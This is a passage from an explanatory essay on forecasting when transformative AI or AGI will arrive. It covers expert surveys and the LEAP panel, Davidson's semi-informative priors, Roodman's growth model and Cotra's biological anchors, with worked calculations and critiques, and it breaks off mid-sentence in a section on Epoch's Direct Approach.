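| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method puts the FAOL median at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The combined forecast covers a much narrower range of dates, mostly because of the switch from mean to median. With the mean, a minority who are sure that full automation is close raise the combined probability in the early years, and a minority who think it may never happen lower it centuries from now. The second group is why the original method doesn't reach an 80% chance of FAOL until 2843. The median doesn't depend on how extreme these minorities are.

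Adamczewski is highly confident that the flexible curves are an improvement, but they make almost no difference to the result. Using the median makes a large difference, but he has "very low" confidence that it is better. He chose it largely for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median of the probabilities for each year or the median of the years for each probability. He also considered a common alternative, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to the difference between a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance. He couldn't use it in its ordinary form because many of the fitted curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single such value overrides all the other forecasts.

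So the combined median of 2073 is not a correction of 2047. Combining the questions is reasonable if the gap between them is only an effect of wording, since there would then be no reason to prefer either. But if many respondents took FAOL to mean adoption, the combined curve mixes forecasts of two different events, and its median doesn't estimate the date of either one.

His more useful recommendation is to stop quoting a single year and instead say that experts think full automation is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, while showing how much they disagree. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. On FAOL alone, opinion about 2080 and 2100 splits into two camps, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so very few experts hold a view close to the central estimate. The researchers don't seem to realise how far apart they are. When AI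 Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

### A panel that answers more than once

Each AI Impacts survey reaches a new set of people, so results can change because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute instead sends new questions to the same people every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it started in June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, the experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

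The institute has asked its panelists more than once how much AI will affect society by 2040. They assign a probability to each level of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a "technology of the decade" (level 7), electricity is a "technology of the century" (level 8) and agriculture is a "technology of the millennium" (level 9). Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average level that experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. These figures cover only people who answered both times, so the averages rose because people changed their answers.

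The launch post also lists the Industrial Revolution as a level 9 technology, so this question is the panel's closest equivalent to a forecast of transformative AI. In spring 2026, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040.

### The panel's date for AGI

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AGI, defined as an affordable system that beats nearly all professionals at desk work. Panelists first estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming that it would.

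The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Multiplying the conditional chances by 0.8 gives the overall ones.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the experts' overall median around 2057 or 2058, about thirty years after they answered. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, but their conditional median was slightly earlier, at 2047, so their overall chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40%.

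Multiplying group medians like this is only approximate, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Imagine three experts who put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%. Assuming it does come by then, they put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 20%, 90% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 19%, 72% and 15%, with a median of 19%. The error disappears if the experts who are most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That pattern seems more natural, so the table's figures are probably close.

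Panelists are also forecasting when there will be agreement that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should therefore answer 2040. The 20% chance of no agreement before 2100 likewise includes futures in which AGI exists but the panel is still divided over whether it counts.

This may partly explain why the experts gave AI a 35% chance of an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by 2040 but only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They may also think that AI can transform society without being able to do every desk job. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, and the 20% comes from medians.

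### A vote share reported as a probability

The institute misreported the answers to one question in the panel's first survey. The question described three scenarios for AI's abilities at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, condenses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, but the institute announced this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

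Critics found two mistakes in that. The first was about what a vote for "rapid" meant. The question was which of three descriptions would fit best, so such a vote wouldn't mean that everything in the rapid scenario had come true. The institute soon accepted this point. The second mistake, which took longer to establish, was to treat a prediction of how many people will vote for something as the probability that it will win. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explains this in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

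Two panelists with very different beliefs could both have answered 30% for rapid progress. One thinks there is a 30% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel votes "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. That averages to 30% of the vote, and "rapid" has a 30% chance of winning. The other is certain that the evidence will be mixed and that three panelists in ten will choose "rapid", so it has no chance of winning. The first panelist might also have answered 0%, since that is the single most likely result. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the answers alone.

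Because no measurement can decide which scenario is closest to reality, the institute uses a later vote to decide, and asking in this way lets it reward panelists who predict that vote well. It has since corrected both the launch post and the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. An automatically generated summary in the comments under the corrected post still gives the old version, "a 23% chance".

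Another complaint was that even the slow scenario is ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less progress had no separate option. One of the report's authors replied that choosing the slow scenario as "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

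The AGI forecast also depends on a future vote, but it doesn't have the vote-share problem. The institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, which is a definite event.

### Who chooses to answer

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted answered its survey, and they may differ from those who didn't. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many researchers who aren't worried about AI had never opened the survey and would have answered differently.

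Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so very few can have left in protest at the content. Grace also considers a 15% response rate normal or even good for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

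Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as the whole group did. This is the most convincing check on the answers about risk, and it makes it unlikely that committed worriers produced that result. It is a much weaker check on the dates, because someone who is excited about how quickly AI is advancing, and not at all worried, might be especially keen to fill in a survey on the future of AI progress.

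The best evidence on whether non-response skewed the dates comes from comparing groups of researchers. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and they expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else. If they had responded at the average rate, the survey would have given a somewhat earlier date. Senior researchers, those with more than 1,000 citations, responded at 69% of the average rate. The effect on the dates is unclear, because AI Impacts reports how seniority relates to views on risk but not on timing.

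### Expertise in AI and skill at forecasting

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might predict AI poorly. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack both practice in forecasting and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. In the *FAQ*, Grace adds that the answers vary so widely that the average respondent must be fairly inaccurate, though the group as a whole could still do well.

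Grace's defence is that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that regulates AI, or decides not to, is betting on some view of the future, even if it never states one. When there is no trustworthy model, the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This is a good argument for running the survey, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the dates, which she calls rough estimates that should lead to more careful analysis.

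The panel allows a more direct comparison because the institute chose some of its members for their forecasting record. In the first three surveys, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. So far, skill in predicting geopolitics hasn't proved to be an advantage in forecasting AI. Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts did, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that test results had outpaced most panelists' near-term forecasts.

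Individual experts disagree a great deal, but their professions seem to explain little of the disagreement. The institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs across its questions. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

Experts' forecasts are more useful when we know the reasons behind them. The panel's members explain their forecasts in writing, and wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three surveys. Most answers to the AI Impacts survey are numbers without explanations, from people who spent about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire. A researcher who answered "20 years" may have been extrapolating from the price of computing, thinking about robots, or repeating a figure heard at a conference, and would have different reasons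 to change their mind in each case.

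## Forecasting from base rates and long-run history

Base-rate forecasts are easier to examine than survey answers because they rest on a few stated inputs and use almost no knowledge of AI itself. Two kinds give very different results. One starts from how long researchers have tried and failed to build AGI. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses this approach and gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2100. The other extrapolates from thousands of years of world economic growth. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits a model to this history in which world output becomes infinite around 2047.

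### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His method works equally well for a run of failures. It assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance p of success, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

1. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, averaged over all values of p. This comes to 1/(n + 1).
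2. By the same reasoning, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2).
3. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next attempt fails after n failures, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore 1/(n + 2).

Davidson, who wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Most people date the field of AI to a conference at Dartmouth in 1956, so by the end of 2020 researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years. The rule therefore puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

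The answer changes if a "trial" is something other than a year. The compute figures below apply Laplace's rule to Davidson's assumptions, which imply about 59 doublings of compute between 1956 and 2020. Another 11 would follow by 2036 if spending on the largest training run reached $100 million, or 21 if it reached $100 billion.

| What counts as one trial | Chance of AGI by 2036 under Laplace's rule |
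|---|---|
| A calendar year | 20% |
| A year of work by one researcher | 71% |
| A doubling of the compute in the largest training run | 16–26% |

The researcher-year figure is so high because the field is growing fast, and most of the research ever done by 2036 would come after 2020.

A worse problem with Laplace's rule is that it starts from a 50% chance of success on the first try. Someone applying it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten. If they had counted in months instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%.

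### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering a particular body of evidence. To set one for AGI, Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and each year heard only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. This person would know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, so Davidson uses a much lower "first-trial probability" than the 50% given by Laplace's rule.

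If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. Davidson's central choice is N = 300, which gives an even chance of success within the first 299 years. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. (A further input controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Halving it from Davidson's usual value gives 3.6%.)

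To choose N, he looked at four reference classes, meaning groups of cases that resemble AGI in some way.

| Reference class | Davidson's evidence | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten, of which he expects fewer than 0.5 to succeed per decade | Below 1/100 |
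| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two so far | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a year | About 1/170 |

Davidson finds the first class most informative and the last class least informative, though he calls all four arguments fairly weak. His preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100 gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

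The start date matters less. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the probability for 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, lowers it to 2.3%. Starting in 5000 BC lowers it to 0.22% if a Bronze Age year counts as much as a modern one. When Davidson weights each year by the pace of technological progress, the 5000 BC start gives 3.1%.

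He also counts trials by research effort, and in one version a trial is a 1% increase in all the AI research done so far. He prefers this to counting every researcher-year equally, which would concentrate almost all the probability of AGI in a couple of decades. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same result as when trials are calendar years. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, so the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. It rises to 15% when a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run, partly because he gives half the weight to a later start date in that version.

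His final estimate averages these versions. In the central case, the versions based on years, research and compute each start with a weight of 30%, and the other 10% goes to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then reduces the weight of the versions under which AGI by 2020 was most likely.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

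Even the high estimate leaves a 65% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never, so a forecast with a median around 2050 must rely on evidence that this method leaves out. The estimates also fall as years pass without AGI. Davidson calculated that if nobody had built it by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would drop from 8.0% to 4.6%.

### The dispute over reference classes

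Forecasters can choose reference classes to suit the answer they want. Davidson's reviewers suggested several alternatives to his, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, and the time between the first idea for a machine and a working one, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. He didn't work out what these would imply, but they seem unlikely to give a higher number than his. Even forecasters who agree on a class can reach very different answers. Davidson's first class allows anything from 1/3000 to 1/50, or from a 0.5% to a 12% chance of AGI by 2036. Its 11 examples are also all successes, a bias he tries to correct for in his cautious estimate.

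A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should apply to other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading or medicine that outpaces ageing, which is a fair test of the method. Davidson included his second class to stop the method from predicting too many breakthroughs, although he puts little trust in the exact limit it gives.

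Another objection is that AI research doesn't consist of separate attempts. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of the report, argued that a "first trial" has no clear meaning or sensible probability. Davidson can avoid part of this problem by estimating the chance of success over 50 or 100 years and then working backwards, so that the length of a trial makes no difference. He also tried a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After about 50 years, that version's yearly chance of AGI was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

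That result holds only if nobody knows how many steps are left. If three independent steps remain and Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of completion by 2036, the chance of completing all three by then is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Knowing something about AI can therefore change the forecast more than any refinement of the prior.

A long run of failures also becomes less informative when conditions change. The rate of 1 in 170 for mathematical conjectures comes from a time when people did all the work. Now that AI solves open problems too, the old rate is no longer a sound basis for predicting how many conjectures will be resolved next year. Similarly, for most of the years since 1956, computers were far too weak to train a modern model. Counting compute instead of years partly accounts for this, but it still assumes that every 1% increase in compute has the same chance of producing AGI.

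### Extrapolating economic growth

Roodman's data begin in 10,000 BCE, when about 4 million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each, and end in 2019, when world output was $73.6 trillion (both in 1990 dollars). Over that period the economy tended to grow faster as it got bigger. The simplest equation for this is:

growth rate = a × Yᵇ

Here Y is world output, and a and b are constants. If b is zero, the growth rate never changes and output grows exponentially. If b is above zero, growth speeds up as output rises, and solving the equation gives:

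Y(t) = [ab(T − t)]^(−1/b)

As the date t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and output goes to infinity.

Points on Roodman's fitted line imply that b is about 0.56, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 47%, and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take about 14, 9 and 6 years. An infinite series of these doublings would take only about 62 years in total.

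Roodman's full model adds random shocks to allow for events like the Black Death. When the model starts from 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043. The 2043 date is the better one to compare with AI timelines, because 30% is about ten times today's growth rate, and Cotra described transformative AI as a roughly tenfold speed-up in growth.

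The equation has some support in economic theory. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy next adds four units to the two it has of each input. That triples each input to six and raises output ninefold, to 36. Growth doesn't explode like this in standard models because technology improves at a fixed rate in them, however much a society spends on research. Roodman finds that implausible, since richer societies invest more in technology.

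The model fits the last two centuries less well. When Roodman tested it using only the data before each date, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. On his fitted line, output grows by a factor of about 2.5 between 2000 and 2019, but actual output only doubled.

Davidson offers an explanation for why growth has not sped up since about 1880. If new ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires an ever larger population to look for them. For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people meant more ideas. Richer families now have fewer children, which breaks the loop. AI could restore it if extra output were spent on more AI systems that do research, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion. But the forecast then depends on when AI will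 be able to do research, which we can't learn from economic history.

### What an infinite date can mean

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made an earlier forecast of this kind. They fitted a similar curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and found that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and on their curve the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025.

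The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected infinite population and thought social, biological or ecological limits would take effect first. Growth instead slowed because people chose to have fewer children, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

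The population growth rate peaked in 1968, but a historian whom Gibbs quotes says the curve's projections remained fairly accurate until about 1993. Total population changes slowly, so a drop in the growth rate takes decades to show. Roodman's model could also seem accurate after growth has departed from it, because output in 2019 was still close to his line although growth had fallen well below the rate the model implied.

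Output can't become infinite, so the equation has to fail before 2047, but it doesn't show how. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up, the model produced a collapse instead of an explosion. The date is therefore useful as evidence against assuming that growth must continue at 2% or 3% a year, but it is not a forecast of AGI. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gets a median of 2047 and argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

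### Updating a base rate on evidence

Defenders of base rates think that using them guards against overconfidence in both directions. Davidson argues that decades of failure to build AGI can't by themselves justify a very low chance of AGI by 2036. To get much below 5%, a person must have expected before research began that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. But the same failures also count against high confidence that AGI is close, unless there is specific evidence that it is.

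Such evidence changes a prior through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, Davidson's 4.6% is odds of 0.048 to 1. If AI's recent progress had a hypothetical likelihood ratio of ten, the new odds would be 0.48 to 1, or a probability of about 33%.

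| Chance of AGI by 2036 before the evidence | After a ratio of 10 | After a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 4.6% | 33% | 83% |
| 18% | 69% | 96% |

Strong evidence can therefore outweigh almost any reasonable prior, but people will disagree about the ratio as they do about reference classes. They can also count the same evidence twice. Two ratios of 10 multiply to 100 only if the second piece of evidence would be just as telling to someone who already knew the first. A record test score and a company's report of faster research may both come from the same new model, in which case the combined ratio could be much closer to 10. In 2021, Davidson thought the state of AI was a reason to lower his estimate for the next few years, and he listed scientific research among the things AI was not close to doing as well as people. AI's results in mathematics are now a reason to raise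 such an estimate.

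## Estimating the computing power needed: the biological anchors model

The biological anchors model, unlike a base rate, starts from a finding about AI itself, which is that neural networks improve fairly predictably as developers train larger ones on more data. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative model, then worked out when a developer could afford it. Her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI, about 2050, was influential. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that Open Philanthropy's view around 2020 amounted to a median of roughly thirty years, and that Cotra's report was the only one it produced that gave that figure.

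The model has five steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the brain does.
2. Use six different "anchors" to turn this into the computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms.
3. Give each anchor a weight.
4. Project how fast algorithms will improve, computation will get cheaper and developers will spend more.
5. Find the probability, for each year, that a developer can afford the computation needed.

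### From the brain to a training run

Cotra's central estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. She assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time the model takes to process what a person could process in one second.

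A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Going by the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, a model this size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ of them, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The cost of training it is then:

training FLOP = F × H × D

- F is the model's computation per subjective second.
- H is the training horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to get one useful learning signal.
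- D is the number of learning signals needed. It grows with the number of parameters raised to the power of about 0.8, so a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data.

The training horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback after every word, while one learning to run a research project might have to work for months before anyone could tell whether a change to it had helped. But developers can break many long tasks into short ones, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones, so she considered horizons from one second to several years plausible.

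In one of her illustrations, developers use a fixed share of the training data for one-second tasks, the same share of what is left for tasks ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is sensitive to that share. It is 15 subjective minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 subjective years if the share is 20%.

*The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* (2023) later tested these assumptions on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The compute needed grew with model size much as Cotra had assumed. However, the data needed was not simply proportional to the horizon, though it is in her formula.

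### The six anchors

Three of the anchors use the formula with different training horizons, whose medians are about 32 seconds (short), 8.8 hours (medium) and one year (long). The medium horizon is 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds, and Cotra's result implies roughly 10¹⁴ learning signals for that anchor. Multiplying these two numbers by 10¹⁶ FLOP per second gives about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundred billion times the training compute of GPT-3.

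The genome anchor uses the same formula but assumes the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. Its training horizon is one to 32 years, because feedback in evolution comes from whole lifetimes.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up. Over 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by about 1,000, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. GPT-3 trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. Babies may also inherit useful knowledge that a model would have to learn. She then lowers the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, since nobody had built transformative AI with them. This raises the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

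The evolution anchor is all the computation done by animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumes an average of 10²¹ animals alive at a time, each with about the brainpower of a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), over 10¹⁶ seconds. This comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Median FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
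| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement. She treats the long horizon as a cautious default but finds the medium one most likely, because shorter tasks and human feedback could plausibly cut the horizon by a factor of 100 to 1,000. She doubts the genome anchor because it implies that developers could spend roughly $2 million to train a model that learns new video games about as well as a person, and nobody had managed this. For the last row, she assumes transformative AI doesn't arrive this century.

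### When a developer could afford it

The other half of the model projects three trends from 2025. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives most of Cotra's central values.

| Input | Cotra's value in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Computation per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion |
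| Spending on the largest training run | Doubles every 2.5 years at first |
| Computation needed for the same result | Halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor |

Cotra based the spending forecast on what a large technology company could raise. The leading firms had $50–100 billion in cash and market values approaching $1 trillion, and she thought they could borrow up to half that value. She concluded that by 2040 one of them might pay $100 billion for the final training run of a transformative model. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, roughly the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

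The medium anchor can be worked through to a year, using 2.5 years as the halving time for algorithms:

1. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. Two halvings since 2020 have cut the computation needed from 3 × 10³⁴ to 7.5 × 10³³ FLOP.
3. The amount needed is about 19 million times the amount a developer can afford, a gap of about 24 doublings.
4. Each of the three trends closes the gap by one doubling every 2.5 years. Together they close it by 1.2 doublings a year.
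5. 24 doublings take 20 years, so the training run becomes affordable in 2045, at a cost of about $260 billion.

The same calculation gives about 2036 for the short horizon and 2058 for the long one, where spending reaches its cap along the way.

### The forecast and its 2022 revision

The full model uses a range of values for the computation needed under each anchor. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, summarises the result as a 10% chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

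Her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 depended heavily on her choice of inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her best guess was 18%, while her conservative inputs gave 2% and her aggressive ones 45%. She thought the model overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She thought it underestimated the chance in the longer run because researchers would probably find other routes to transformative AI.

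In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. Hadshar explains that Cotra now thought a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025, nearly ten times her earlier figure. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as her reference chip, large companies paid between a third and half of the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. However, a fall in technology shares made her less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

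Cheaper computation can't account for most of the ten-year shift. In the worked example, it brings the date forward only from 2045 to about 2042. In her 2022 update, Cotra also lowered the bar for transformative AI to AI that can automate AI research, and she considered short training horizons more likely. Moving from the medium horizon to the short one brings the date in the example forward by nine years.

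### Can biology tell us what machines need?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that the amount of computation biology uses is poor evidence of what a machine needs, because the two may work in completely different ways. The number of calculations performed by all the nematodes that ever lived depends on how many worms the soil could feed. An engineer who knows how to build a mind doesn't have to repeat those calculations, and one who doesn't know may fail even with that much computation.

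Yudkowsky also thought that such forecasts had a bad record. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had earlier used the brain's computing power to estimate a date for human-level AI, and that date passed without it. Open Philanthropy defended Cotra's method by saying that it would have pointed to about 2050 even if someone had used it years earlier. In *Biological Anchors*, his first essay on the dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander paraphrases Yudkowsky as answering that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI thirty years away.

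*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) explains why adding more estimates may not help. Multiplying five rough guesses that are each wrong by a factor of about two typically gives a result that is wrong by a factor of less than five, because some errors cancel. But the method fails if the guesser doesn't understand one of the quantities and could be wrong about it by any amount. Averaging six anchors doesn't solve this if all six come from the same poor understanding of how intelligence works.

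Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions Cotra had not made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised but thinks the model is still useful for setting limits on timelines. It estimates when developers could afford to build transformative AI by a crude and expensive method. If they find a better method first, transformative AI comes sooner. He considers even the evolution anchor informative, because machine learning finds solutions much faster than natural selection does, so 10⁴¹ FLOP should be more than enough.

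This is a good defence of the claim that transformative AI is likely by 2100, but a much weaker defence of 2050 as a median, because an upper limit on the time needed gives no reason to expect AI near that limit. Karnofsky had written in 2021 that his best guesses were similar to the model's, so he was using it as more than an upper limit. He also granted that computation might not be the main obstacle. A developer who can pay for the training run still needs a way for the model to practise a task like scientific research a huge number of times.

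Yudkowsky didn't offer a date of his own, but he expected AGI before 2050. He thought that if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would find better ones in the meantime. He and Karnofsky agreed that AI could come much sooner than the model's median, but they disagreed about whether the calculation was worth doing.

A later criticism gives some support to Yudkowsky's joke about thirty years. Cotra estimated how much less efficient machines are than brains partly by comparing other inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later. Yet the model treats the result as the requirement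 for 2020 and counts algorithmic progress from there. If Cotra had made the same estimate in 2030 and counted from then, the worked date would have been about three years later.

### Epoch's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, uses scaling laws instead of biology. These are equations, fitted to past training runs, that predict how a model's errors shrink as its training compute grows. *Timelines to Transformative AI* notes that both this method and Cotra's assume that scaling up will keep producing more capable AI.

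The Direct Approach estimates how much compute a model needs to produce text that a judge can't tell apart from a human expert's. The idea is that a model able to do this for a whole scientific paper could probably do much of the intellectual work behind one.

Suppose each token (a word or part of a word) gives a perfect judge a small amount of evidence, d, that a machine wrote the text. Scaling laws predict d, because it is the gap between the model's average prediction error and the lowest error possible. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure must reach odds of 9 to 1. The evidence adds up as the logarithm of the odds, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. The number of tokens the judge needs is therefore about:

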